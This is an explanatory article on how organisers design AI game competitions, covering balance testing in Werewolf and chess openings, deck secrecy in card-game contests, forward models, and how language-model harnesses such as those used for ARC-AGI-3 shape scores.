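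Organisers can choose openings that are too unbalanced. In a discussion titled *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user describes a 1,000-game match between two copies of Stockfish, one of which could examine twice as many positions per move. The user estimates that about a quarter of the 500 openings were so lopsided that each copy won with the favoured side, leaving the pair of games tied despite this advantage.

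It also takes many games to tell openings apart. Flick and colleagues simulated studies with 290 games for each of ten openings, whose true win rates had a standard deviation of three percentage points. The opening that won most often in a study was truly the best only about 44 per cent of the time. An organiser looking for the most balanced opening would face the same difficulty.

### Balancing Werewolf

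In the party game Werewolf, the sides differ in size, knowledge and powers, so swapping seats does not make the game itself more balanced. Game Arena's version has eight players. Two are werewolves and know each other, while the other six, the village team, don't know anyone else's role at the start. Each night the werewolves choose a victim. One member of the village team, the Seer, learns another player's role, and another, the Doctor, protects someone from the werewolves. Each day the survivors talk and then vote to remove a player. The village wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the others in number.

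Pilot games under the standard rules strongly favoured the village. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues identified an exploit in which the Seer announced their role immediately and the Doctor protected them every night. The werewolves could not kill the Seer, who went on exposing players one by one. This left little need for persuasion or deception, which the contest was supposed to test.

The team tried four sets of rules and ran 500 games with each. One model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, played all eight seats.

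| Rules | Changes from the row above | Village win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| No self-protection | The Doctor may not protect themselves | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Fixed order | Tied votes remove nobody, instead of a random player; players speak and vote in a fixed order, instead of starting from a random player | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Final | The Doctor may not protect the same player two nights in a row; the first speaker and first voter rotate | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

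The final rules made the game more even, but the experiment can't show which change was responsible. The only clear drop, from 72.4 to 60.6 per cent, came when the rules on ties and on playing order changed together. Only the ban on protecting the same player twice running directly breaks the exploit, but it was introduced in the last step alongside another change to the playing order, and the drop there was small enough to be chance. Testing every combination of the four changes would have taken 16 sets of rules and 8,000 games, about a quarter of the 31,472 games that the organisers played for the ranking.

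The balance may also differ for other models, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) found that werewolves were stronger relative to villagers when Gemini played both sides than when GPT did. The contest also puts different models on the same team, which the self-play games did not cover. Game Arena's separate ratings for each role help with this, but a few hundred self-play games with two or three other models would have been a useful check on the rules.

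### Why an even split is not enough

If the shortcut for two-player games also applies to Werewolf, the standard rules would have needed only about 28 per cent more games than perfectly even rules, so the imbalance alone was a modest problem. The exploit was more serious because it let a team win by following a recipe. It would still have been serious if the werewolves had had an equally good recipe and each side had won half the time.

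A game can give equal players a 50 per cent win rate and still be a poor test, as a coin toss shows. A good test also does not need that balance, since unbalanced chess openings separate strong programs better than the standard position does. Making the sides more equal can even make a test worse. In another game that Cauwet and colleagues constructed, the pie rule lowers the stronger player's win rate from 95 to 90 per cent.

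Self-play shows whether one side has an advantage, but not whether a better agent would win more often, because the players are always equally strong. To test that, an organiser needs matches between agents of different strength, with each agent playing both sides. The Stockfish match is a convenient model because giving one copy twice the search makes it stronger without the need for a new agent.

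## Deciding what entrants may know in advance: decks, cards and whole games

Entrants spend weeks or months preparing their agents for whatever the organiser has told them to expect. If they know which deck their agent will play, they can write a rule for every card in it; otherwise, the agent has to handle cards during the match that its programmer never planned for. The table lists the main options, starting with the one where entrants know the most in advance.

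| What entrants know before the final | Example | What the agent must do without their help |
|---|---|---|
| Every deck | Hearthstone AI Competition, 2018 | Play familiar cards well |
| Some of the decks | Hearthstone AI Competition, 2019 and 2020 | Play an unfamiliar deck |
| Every card, with the choice of deck left to them | The same contest's second track; the 2026 Pokémon card challenge | Play one chosen deck against whatever the others bring |
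| The kinds of card, but not the cards | Legends of Code and Magic, 2022 | Judge new cards, build a deck and play it |
| The kind of game, but not the games | General Game Playing; General Video Game AI | Work out how to play a new game |

### Known and held-out decks in Hearthstone

A Hearthstone deck has 30 cards, and in 2019 players could choose them from more than 2,000. Many cards are strong only in combination. Dockhorn and Mostaghim (2019), in *Introducing the Hearthstone-AI Competition*, give the example of Murlocs, creatures that are weak alone but strengthen one another. An agent that rates each card separately will misplay a deck full of Murlocs, so skill with one deck may not carry over to another.

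The competition had two tracks. In one, the organisers supplied the decks and every agent had to play all of them. In the other, entrants brought their own.

| Edition | Decks supplied | Entries | Winner's win rate | Own-deck entries | Winning deck and win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 known | 33 | 76.0% | 17 | Jade Druid, 95% |
| 2019 | 3 known, 3 held out | 16 | 57.7%, among four finalists | 15 | Odd Paladin, 79.6% |
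| 2020 | 6 known, 3 held out | 23 | 72.3% | 18 | Pirate Warrior, 65.5% |

The three decks of 2018 covered quick attack, slow control and a style in between. Dockhorn (2018), in *2018 Results Hearthstone AI Competition*, concluded that they were poorly balanced. The schedule compensated for this by having every pair of agents play all nine combinations of decks. Dockhorn and Mostaghim (2019), in *2019 Results Hearthstone AI Competition*, describe a simpler solution for the following year, when both agents in a game always had the same deck. Neither agent could then have the better deck, but the organisers had also hoped that agents would work out what the opponent was holding and exploit it. The change removed that test, because an agent that assumed its opponent had the same deck would have been right every time. The 2020 edition went back to playing all combinations, of which there were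 now 81.

Agents that used search did best throughout. The leading agents of 2018 either simulated possible moves or scored positions with a formula tuned by an evolutionary algorithm. In 2020, the top three in both tracks all used versions of dynamic lookahead, a search method that an earlier winner had introduced. The organisers published each year's agents, and many entrants built on them. The organisers also allowed plenty of time for search. The 2019 paper gives the limit as 60 seconds per turn, but Kowalski and Miernik give it as 30.

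The long-term goal of the supplied-deck track was an agent that could play any deck. Comparing the entries' results with known and secret decks would show how close they came. The organisers' results for 2019 and for 2020 (Dockhorn and Mostaghim, 2020, *2020 Results Hearthstone AI Competition*) contain only overall win rates, which can hide a large difference between the two. An agent in the 2020 edition held a secret deck in a third of its games. If it won 75 per cent of games with known decks and 60 per cent with secret ones, its overall rate would be 70 per cent, the same as that of an agent that won 70 per cent with every deck. The second agent would be closer to the stated goal, but they would tie in the ranking. Calculating separate win rates for known and secret decks would require no extra games.

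The choice of deck combinations also affects how much a held-out deck reveals. With six known decks and three secret ones, 36 of the 81 combinations involve only known decks and nine involve only secret ones. The 2019 schedule was a harder test in this respect, because half its games used a deck that no entrant had seen.

A contest that runs for years also needs a steady supply of new held-out decks. The three secret decks of 2019 were among the six known ones in 2020. Reusing them for practice was sensible, but it meant the organisers needed three new secret decks.

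### When entrants bring their own decks

Entrants in the Hearthstone contest mostly avoided free deck building, which looks harder than playing a supplied deck and is a large part of the skill in the commercial game. Kowalski and Miernik report that entrants used popular decks that human players had already found to work. The 2020 call for entries from the Hearthstone AI Competition lists the six known decks of the supplied-deck track, including a Pirate Warrior, a Jade Shaman and a Reno Kazakus Mage. The winner of that year's own-deck track played a Pirate Warrior, and the two agents that shared third place played the other two types.

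The own-deck ranking also mixes the quality of the deck with the quality of play. Lars Wagner's agent won 95 per cent of its games in 2018 with a Jade Druid deck, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the deck. The following year, two agents with different methods both played Jade Druid and finished second and third, with 77.9 and 76.4 per cent. One would expect such similar results if the deck mattered a lot, though two agents are weak evidence. But good play evidently mattered too, whatever the deck, since Max Frick and Ünal Akkaya came first with the supplied decks in 2018 and second with their own, and Kai Bornemann came third in both tracks.

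An organiser could separate the strength of the program from that of the deck by making every agent play every submitted deck. That would penalise agents written for a single deck, which may or may not suit the contest's purpose. If the aim is to find the strongest combination of deck and program, the own-deck track measured it correctly. By 2020 the organisers thought the competition had gone stale and asked for ideas for a new task, but the competition did not run again.

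### How a known card list emptied the draft

In Legends of Code and Magic, entrants didn't know which cards the draft would offer, but they could still plan their decks in advance by giving their agents a fixed ranking of cards. Rankings were easy to copy, because anyone on CodinGame could play a match against anyone else's agent on a chosen seed, and each match showed thirty of that agent's choices. Entrants could also improve their rankings before the competition. For one of the 2020 editions, the entrant behind the agent Coac changed only its card rankings.

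Ranking cards works only if a card's value depends little on the rest of the deck. Some players tried to balance cheap and expensive cards, as human players of such games usually do, but Kowalski and Miernik found no significant benefit from doing so. This may be because the game was simplified to make it fast and easy to search, leaving few rules by which one card strengthens another.

Kowalski and Miernik concluded that only the battle phase of the contest still mattered. Letting players pick freely from the 160 cards would not have helped, because entrants could have worked out the best deck offline, as they had in Hearthstone. Version 1.5, used in 2022, therefore generates new cards for every match, so entrants cannot rank particular cards in advance. Both agents see the same 120 cards and may pick up to 30, with at most two copies of any card. They have four seconds to choose, as long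 as the whole draft used to take.

Entrants can still prepare a formula that rates any card from its cost, attack, defence and abilities. Such a formula is more general than a list because it has to work on cards its author has never seen. Inspirai, which came third in 2022 with a 68 per cent win rate, used a formula adapted from Coac's. MugenSlayerAttackOnDuraraBallV3 used a cruder method, concentrating on the lowest-cost cards with a newly added ability, and won 42 per cent, although its battle play was also simple.

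Neural networks became the most common approach at the same time, with four of the six entries using one. A strong learning agent would probably have won under the old rules too. ByteRL's developers also trained a version of their winning agent for those rules, and its win rate against all the 2021 entries was more than 20 percentage points above the runner-up's. The published results compare only whole agents, so they don't show how much good deck building was worth under the new rules. One could measure this by giving the same battle program decks from different builders.

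### The price of generated cards

A random generator doesn't test cards against each other, as human designers do before releasing them. Kowalski and Miernik mention a blue item that costs nothing to play and deals 99 damage in a game where players start with 30 health, so whoever draws it wins at once. Other cards do nothing. Kowalski and Miernik defend both extremes as tests of whether an agent can recognise a good card.

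That defence holds only while some agents fail the test. Suppose both agents spot the winning card and take two copies each. A player who has seen ten cards from a thirty-card deck has a 56 per cent chance of having drawn at least one copy. By the time both players have seen ten, there is an 81 per cent chance that one of them has drawn the card and won. Luck therefore mostly decides a match between competent agents. Mirrored matches stop that luck from favouring either agent, but the organiser still has to run more games to find out which is better.

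An organiser could reduce the problem by simulating each card set and rejecting it if one card wins too often. Shadarevian and colleagues used simulation to reject most of their generated betting games. The filter would have to allow some imbalance, because a set in which all the cards are equally good leaves nothing to choose between. Another drawback was that agents from earlier editions could not play under the new rules, so new entrants could not be tested against them.

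In Tales of Tribute, players buy their cards from a shared row during the match, so entrants cannot bring ready-made decks. The game does not generate cards, and IEEE Conference on Games' *Tales of Tribute Competition* puts their number at about 200, all of which entrants can study. A prepared rating of each card still helps, but the agent must also consider what it has already bought and what it would leave for the opponent.

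### The Pokémon card challenge

Entrants to the Pokémon Trading Card Game AI Battle Challenge, which opened on Kaggle in June 2026, build their own decks by choosing 60 cards from a designated list. The list has 1,267 cards, according to *Play the competition's Pokémon TCG against a trained agent*, a web page where visitors can try the game. According to the competition's *FAQ*, the agent does not have to take part in deck building, so a person can choose all the cards.

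The first stage was a ladder that accepted entries from 16 June to 17 August. A team could submit five agents a day, or about 300 over the whole period, and could change its deck each time in response to what others were playing. Kaggle published game logs, and the entrant cosmiccreature explains in *Cosmic's PTCG Competition #1/?* that these showed the exact decks of roughly the top 200 players and every move their agents made. A leader's deck was therefore even easier to copy than a draft ranking had been on CodinGame, but the leader's play was harder to copy because the logs didn't include the program that chose the moves.

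Dragapult-EX accounts for about half of play at human tournaments, and the organisers supplied a simple agent that used it, but cosmiccreature found that nobody was doing well with it in the first three weeks. One possible reason is that the deck needs more planning than early agents could manage. Many followed a list of priorities and chose one action at a time. Cosmiccreature watched one spend four cards to fetch a particular card and then shuffle it back into the deck. If this explanation is right, a deck's strength depends on the player, and an expert's best deck may be a poor choice for a weak program. Cosmiccreature praises a deck built around the Pokémon Lopunny for having a real plan against Dragapult and for being played far better than the rest.

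The ladder paid no prize money. Teams could then submit a written report on their strategy by 14 September, and the organisers offered $30,000 to each of the best eight. Experts from The Pokémon Company and two AI companies judged the reports on the agent's stability, the idea behind the deck and the ladder result. These eight teams also qualified for a second round, planned for late 2026, with a first prize of $50,000.

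Judging the deck idea separately limits the benefit of copying, because a team that took the leading deck from the logs could climb the ladder but would have little to write about. But it also makes the final order depend partly on the judges' opinions, which most game contests avoid, and it rewards the people as much as the program. That suits a contest meant to entertain fans and attract developers. For a researcher who wants to know which agent plays best, the ladder is a better guide, though each result there reflects both the agent and its deck.

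### Games unseen until the final

The General Game Playing competition hides the game itself. AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* states that entrants learn beforehand only how the organisers have classified the games, for example by number of players or by whether positions can repeat. Programmers have no time to help their agents, because each agent receives the rules shortly before play, often 30 to 120 seconds ahead (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019, *Ludii as a Competition Platform*).

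Most of the games are still variants of well-known board games or puzzles, so an entrant can prepare for the type of game without knowing the exact one. Stephenson and his co-authors also distinguish new games from games that the organiser picks from a public collection without announcing the choice. If an entrant has enough computing power to prepare for every game in the collection, keeping the choice secret achieves little.

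General Video Game AI goes further in one respect, because its agents never receive the rules. They see the current state of an arcade-style game and can simulate what a move would do, but must discover the aim themselves. The first edition, in 2014, is especially useful because the organisers published results for known and hidden games side by side. Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues describe three sets of ten games, with five levels per game, in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*. Entrants received the first set to use at home. They never saw the second, but could submit an agent to a server and learn its scores on those games. The third set stayed secret until the final.

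| Agent | Final place | Public games won | Hidden games with scores won | Final games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adrienctx | 1 | 80% | 48% | 51% |
| JinJerry | 2 | 66% | 28% | 43% |
| Organisers' tree-search baseline | 3 | 54% | 22% | 32% |
| culim | 6 | 18% | 12% | 25% |
| Random baseline | 14 | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| LCU 14 | 18 | 26% | 10% | 11% |

The top three finished in the same order on all three sets, but they won much less often on games their programmers hadn't seen. The hidden games may have been harder, but that can't fully explain the drop on the final set, where the random baseline won slightly more often than on the public games.

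Testing entrants on secret games can expose programs that rely on knowing the public ones, and LCU 14 is the clearest example. It followed hand-written rules, some based on particular public games. On those games it won more than twice as often as random play, but in the final it came last, doing worse than random play. It would have placed tenth of eighteen in a contest on the public games alone. The entry culim rose from sixteenth on the public games to sixth in the final. It used a general learning method that started afresh in each game, so a change of games was less likely to hurt it.

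Preparing on public games isn't harmful in itself. JinJerry's programmer also tuned that agent on them, adjusting how much weight it gave to aims such as exploring new areas and collecting objects. These aims made sense in many games, and the agent still came second.

Below the top three, agents' rankings on the public games were a poor predictor of their final rankings. The rank correlation between the two is 0.62 for all eighteen agents but only 0.35 without the top three. Chance explains some of this weak correlation, since each agent played just 50 public games, compared with 500 in the final. The hidden games with published scores predicted the final rankings no better, with a correlation of 0.53.

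The unseen games were not wholly new here either. Perez and colleagues sorted the games so that the three sets had similar features, and every kind of game in the final had appeared earlier. They deliberately left one feature out of the public set, a rare event worth far more than everything else. In *Eggomania*, for example, saving an egg earns 1 point and killing the chicken earns 100. The organisers wanted to see whether any agent would discover such a reward without its programmer having planned for it.

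The organisers of the 2014 contest, like the Hearthstone organisers, planned to reuse the secret set. That year's final games would become the next edition's hidden games with scores, and the organisers would write ten new games for the next final. Writing new games is probably the largest recurring task in running a contest on hidden games.

### Openings that language models already know

Organisers can't decide what information a language model starts with about a popular game, because its training data already contains a great deal about the game. A similar problem arises when test questions appear in training data. A model might play the first ten moves of a chess game well by reproducing moves from published games, even if it has little skill at chess.

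Game Arena's second chess contest was a partial check on this. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues imposed 20 popular openings, each consisting of one move by each side, instead of letting the models repeat their favourite. The two Gemini models at the top swapped places, but the order of the eleven models otherwise stayed the same. No rating moved by more than 75 Elo points, which is within the uncertainty of about 100 points either way. The third-placed model was roughly 300 points behind the leaders in both versions.

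The ranking therefore didn't depend on one favourite opening. This may be because the models, as evaluated by the chess program Stockfish, were about level in the opening and differed more in the middle of the game. Weak models also made most of their illegal moves later in the game. In games with many illegal moves, only about 10 to 20 per cent of them came in the first half, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorised openings.

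This was a mild check, though, because popular openings are the ones that appear most often in the models' training data, and many published games continue from the position after one move by each side. The experiment shows that the models could manage a wider range of familiar openings, but it doesn't show how they would play without any. To test that, an organiser would have to start games from positions that people rarely reach, such as a shuffled back row of pieces.

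## What an agent may see, do and simulate

During a match, an agent sees only what the referee sends it. The organiser decides how much of the game to show, in what form, and whether the agent can simulate a move before playing it. These choices vary widely between contests.

| Contest | What the agent receives at each move | Rules of the game | Simulator during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Video Game AI, 2014 | Every object's type and position | Secret | Supplied |
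| General Game Playing | The players' latest moves | Supplied just before play | The agent builds one from the rules |
| Tales of Tribute | What a human player would know | Public | Supplied, with guesses for hidden cards |
| Legends of Code and Magic | The visible cards, as text | Public | Entrants write their own |
| Game Arena chess | The position and past moves, as text | Public | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Each picture of the game, as text | Secret | None |

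### Planning with a forward model

Agents in General Video Game AI have 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Perez and colleagues explain that the agent receives an object that holds the current state of the game and also works as a forward model. The agent can copy this object and advance the copy by one step with any action, without affecting the real game.

Suppose the agent's character stands between an enemy and a coin. The agent copies the state, moves the character left in the copy, and finds that the character has died. It makes a fresh copy, moves right three times, and finds that the score has gone up. It keeps trying sequences until time is nearly up, then plays the first move of the sequence with the best result. At the next move, it starts again from the real state. If each simulated step took 0.05 milliseconds, the agent could try 80 ten-step sequences before every move.

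Most of these games contain random events, so the same sequence of actions can end differently each time and the agent has to try it more than once. The organiser also has to make sure the copy doesn't include the real game's random number generator, which would let the agent predict the coming random events.

A forward model lets an agent play a game whose rules it has never seen, because the agent can simulate a move to see its effect. Having a forward model strongly favours search. In 2014, the organisers' own tree-search baseline, which used no game-specific knowledge, finished third of eighteen.

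Agents that learn from experience are at a disadvantage in such a contest. At the speed assumed above, a searching agent sees the results of 800 simulated steps for every real one, and there is no penalty for dying in a simulation. General Video Game AI therefore added a separate learning track in 2017, with no forward model, and the original contest became the planning track. Agents in the learning track can find out what a move does only by making it, so they have to improve by playing a game repeatedly. The two tracks are ranked separately, so a learning method can rank well without beating methods that look ahead.

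Access to a forward model does not guarantee that search will win. Kowalski and colleagues ran a tournament between their sample agents for Tales of Tribute. Among the five strongest, a Monte Carlo tree search won 65.7 per cent of its games and a set of hand-written rules won 63.9 per cent, too close to separate them. The winning entry of 2023 also searched, but it judged positions using a formula tuned by its developers and card ratings from human players. It beat the hand-written rules in 93 per cent of games. Both search agents had the same forward model, so the large difference in their results came from how they used it.

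Withholding the forward model prevents search only if the rules are also secret. Legends of Code and Magic supplied no simulator during play, but its rules were public, so entrants could write their own, and Coac won the first academic edition by searching. ByteRL won the last edition by learning, but it also needed a simulator to play practice games before the contest.

### Simulating hidden cards

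In a card game, a simple copy of the game state would include the opponent's hand. The organiser has to remove that hand, but the agent must then put other cards in its place to simulate the opponent's reply.

SabberStone, the simulator in the Hearthstone contest, fills the opponent's hand with dummy cards. This keeps the real hand secret, but the dummies give no information about what the opponent might do, so an agent has to replace them with its own guesses to plan for the opponent's reply.

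The Tales of Tribute simulator hides information that a player would not have. It merges the opponent's hand and draw pile into one list, because a careful player would know which cards the opponent owns but not which of them are in hand. It also sorts the agent's own draw pile alphabetically to hide the order. To simulate a move, the agent must supply a seed, which the simulator uses to pick one possible arrangement of all the hidden cards. The organiser must keep the seed of the real match secret, because an agent that had it could reconstruct the actual order.

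The 2023 winner ran five searches, each on a different seed, divided its time between them, and chose the move with the best average score. If there is a one-in-five chance that the next card will ruin a plan, then about a third of the time none of the five seeds will produce such a card. More seeds would reduce that risk but leave less time for each search.

Sampling also has a weakness that extra seeds don't fix. Suppose a player can make a safe move that wins 70 per cent of the time, or wait a turn and then attack one of two face-down cards. One is a trap that loses the game, and attacking the other wins it. Each sampled arrangement specifies which card is the trap, so the simulated player can always attack the other one. Waiting therefore scores 100 per cent, however many arrangements are sampled. In the real game the player would have to guess, and would win only half the time. Researchers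 call this error strategy fusion, because the search combines different plans for situations that the player can't tell apart.

A simulator can therefore keep every card secret and still lead agents to poor decisions when they use it in the simplest way. This may be desirable in a research contest, because the organiser wants to test how well agents handle hidden information, among other things. But entrants should know that the supplied simulator doesn't handle hidden information for them.

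A person playing Tales of Tribute has to remember which cards the opponent has bought, but the simulator lists them for agents, along with every legal move. This makes agents easier to write and keeps the contest focused on planning, though the results then don't measure how well agents remember.

### When entrants write the simulator

If the organiser supplies no simulator, every team that wants to use search has to write one, and the result depends partly on whose simulator is fastest and most accurate. Legends of Code and Magic allowed only a fraction of a second per turn, so an agent with a slow simulator had little time to look ahead.

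Rubin's engine for that game runs 443 times as fast as the usual training software, which shows how much simulators can differ in speed. If there are ten options at every step and a program checks them all, a 443-fold speed-up lets it look between two and three steps further ahead in the same time. Two teams with the same search method could therefore get very different results just because one has a faster simulator. Accuracy also matters, because an agent with a slightly wrong simulator will plan for a different game from the one it is playing.

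Supplying a simulator reduces these differences but doesn't remove them, because a team can still write a faster one. Kowalski and colleagues report that their simulator played 1,000 games between two random agents in 2.5 seconds on one processor and 8.5 seconds on an older one. Even on the older processor, it could play more than 1,000 complete games in a ten-second turn, although an agent that computes its moves instead of choosing them at random would get through far fewer. Entrants have less reason to replace a simulator this fast.

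A shared simulator also ties entrants to a programming language. Tales of Tribute agents are mainly written in C#, and those in other languages exchange text messages with the game through an adapter. In Legends of Code and Magic, all agents communicated with the game through text, which treated all languages alike but left entrants to build everything else. This suits a programming contest, where writing fast code is part of the skill. A shared simulator is better for comparing search methods because fewer other things differ between the entries.

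### Harness rules for language models

For a language model, the harness determines what the model sees and how it can act. In Game Arena's chess contest, the model receives the list of moves so far and the current position in a standard notation. The position alone would be enough to choose a move, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that some early models had trouble reading the notation and played better when they were also given the moves. The prompt also asks for the model's strongest move, because a model might otherwise try to play a friendly or entertaining game.

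The model gets no list of legal moves, and it loses the game if it gives four illegal answers in a row. The harness ignores small notation errors, such as a missing symbol for check, so these don't use up a retry.

The number of retries strongly affects what the contest measures. Suppose a model gives an illegal answer one time in ten, at random, and has to make 40 moves in a game. It would forfeit 98.5 per cent of its games with no retries, 33 per cent with one retry and 0.4 per cent with three. A strict rule would therefore rank models mostly by how reliably they produce legal moves, while the actual rule leaves more room for differences in strategy.

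Real errors are less random than this calculation assumes. A model that has lost track of a piece will probably make the same mistake again, so three retries help it less. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues often saw models in check propose moves that left the king under attack. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. Part of the gap between strong and weak models may therefore come from difficulty keeping track of the board. An organiser could measure this by rerunning the contest with the legal moves listed.

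If a model attempts two illegal actions in a row in Game Arena's poker contest, the harness makes it check when there is no bet to call and fold otherwise. The model therefore loses at most what it has already put into that hand, whereas in chess, illegal moves can lose it the whole game.

The poker prompt tells the model to maximise its expected winnings. Without this instruction, a model might reasonably protect its chips or play for entertainment, and a low score would reflect a different aim rather than weak play. The prompt also recommends starting from game-theory-optimal play, which no opponent can exploit, and departing from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. Stating the aim makes the comparison fairer, but recommending a strategy removes part of the test, because the models no longer have to work out what kind of play is best.

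The harness also changes the game by showing both players each other's cards after each hand, even if one of them folded. Human players usually have to infer what a folded hand contained. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues revealed the cards so that models could adapt to each other within 100 hands. This makes the contest a better test of adaptation but a less direct test of ordinary poker.

In the Werewolf harness, each reply has a private field for reasoning and a public field for the message or vote, so a werewolf can plan a lie without revealing it to the other players. The prompt also includes an instruction for models to put the team's victory before their own survival, because a villager may need to sacrifice itself to expose a werewolf.

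### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

The effect of a harness is clearest in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official ARC-AGI-3 results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's engineers changed both settings so that the harness kept the reasoning from one action to the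 next and used compaction, which summarises a long history, instead of deletion. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text as before.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. But a harness can suit some models better than others even when it is the same for all of them. According to The Decoder, the dispute was about whether ARC Prize's approach was neutral, because it may have relied on an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Anthropic's Claude.

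ARC Prize has since reported results for two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories, using features that the model's maker provides. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both setups at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

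| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More effort mostly improved scores with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct what it had lost, but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Scores were higher with the Provider Adapter, and the maximum-effort run cost about $17,000, compared with about $26,000 with the Standard harness.

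The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. ARC Prize scored it at 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter and about 30 percentage points lower on the Standard harness.

The Provider Adapter can therefore no longer distinguish much between the best models, while the Standard harness still can. But the remaining gap in Standard scores may have little to do with solving puzzles. GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of them when it kept its reasoning, so its lower Standard score mainly reflects how well it wrote notes for itself. ARC Prize argues that a truly general intelligence should also manage without keeping its reasoning. That is reasonable to test, but it is a different ability from learning an unfamiliar game.

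### A uniform harness or each entrant's best

The main argument for a uniform harness is that it prevents one model from winning because its maker put more work into the surrounding software. It also allows comparisons over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the arrival of artificial general intelligence on the basis of the 99.9 per cent score. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent would exaggerate the progress between the two models, because only the lower figure came from the official harness. The comparable rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still very large.

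The argument for letting each entrant use its best harness is that people use models with their usual features switched on. A low score without those features is weak evidence that a model can't do the task. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in the official results, but Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, got 99.95 per cent from the same model using its own harness.

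Allowing custom settings for only one model could also change which model wins. Opus 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the official results, but Sol scored 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings, which was higher than Opus 5's official score. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Sol's came from the public games, where it scored higher than in the official results even with the official harness.

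Besides preserving a model's reasoning, a custom harness can let the model write and run programs. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in one such harness, called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and the guards' movements. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened in the game. GPT-6 Astra had in effect built its own forward model and could search with it, though the organiser supplied neither a simulator nor the rules. According to ARC Prize, an early prize-winner in the ARC-AGI-3 contest for outside entrants also played by writing and running code. It used a small language model that anyone can download.

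A uniform harness would make no sense for that contest, because the entrants' software is much of what the contest compares. When the aim is to compare models, publishing results from both a uniform and a custom harness on the same games is better than choosing one. The uniform harness shows how the models rank under the same conditions, and the custom one shows whether those conditions caused a poor result. GPT-6 Astra's scores at maximum effort differed by 36 percentage points between the two. ARC Prize also limits what the custom harness may add, since the Provider Adapter manages memory and contains no tools for solving particular games. Without such a limit, the organiser would have to check each custom harness for built-in knowledge of the games.

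### Programs against people

Comparisons with people raise the same questions about what each side sees and can do. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and counted their actions. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, but that median covers only people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent, even though at least some people could solve every game. "Human level" can therefore mean quite different scores on the same benchmark.

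People also played under different conditions from the models. They saw pictures instead of text and had no tools for writing code or taking notes. ARC Prize therefore treats the PRO-LONG result as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

Canaan and colleagues divide such differences into seven dimensions of fairness. The last column of the table covers how far an organiser could remove the differences in each dimension.

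| Dimension | Example of a difference | Could rules remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A program reads exact positions; a person looks at a screen | Largely, by giving both the same view |
| Output | A program names a target; a person has to click on it | Partly; speed is easier to limit than precision |
| Experience | A program practises for the equivalent of many lifetimes | Only in hours of practice, not in what each side learns from them |
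| Knowledge | A program consults a stored table of openings | Yes for separate tables, but not for knowledge inside a trained network |
| Computing power | A program simulates thousands of positions | A rule can cap it, but no unit measures both sides |
| Psychology | Only the person gets tired or frightened | No |
| Common sense | A person guesses that a cracked wall will break | No, except by choosing games where it doesn't help |

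What an agent may see and do matters less in board games than in real-time games. A human assistant entered Lee Sedol's moves for AlphaGo and placed its stones on the board. Using a camera and a robotic arm instead would have been harder to build and would not have made the match fairer. In a real-time game such as StarCraft II, seeing more of the map or acting faster can decide a battle.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, beat two professional players in private matches. It could see the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from both players, whereas a person sees one part in detail and has to move the camera to see another. DeepMind then trained a version that also had to move a camera, and it lost a public match to one of the same professionals. The camera probably made the contest fairer, but one match isn't enough evidence that it caused the loss.

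DeepMind also limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute. Madan (2020) argues in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans* that even the same number of actions would not make the sides equal, because people waste many of theirs and a program doesn't have to. In one match, AlphaStar moved damaged soldiers to the back of its army just before they would have died. Human players know this tactic but can't carry it out as precisely. AlphaStar could also click on units at the edge of the screen when only a few of their pixels were visible. A stricter limit on speed would offset some of this advantage in precision, but it would do so by handicapping the program's decisions.

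OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, received the health and attack strength of every visible unit directly, while a person has to click on each unit to see them. OpenAI gave it a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, about the same as a person's, but its five players still coordinated their abilities in ways that looked impossible for a human team.

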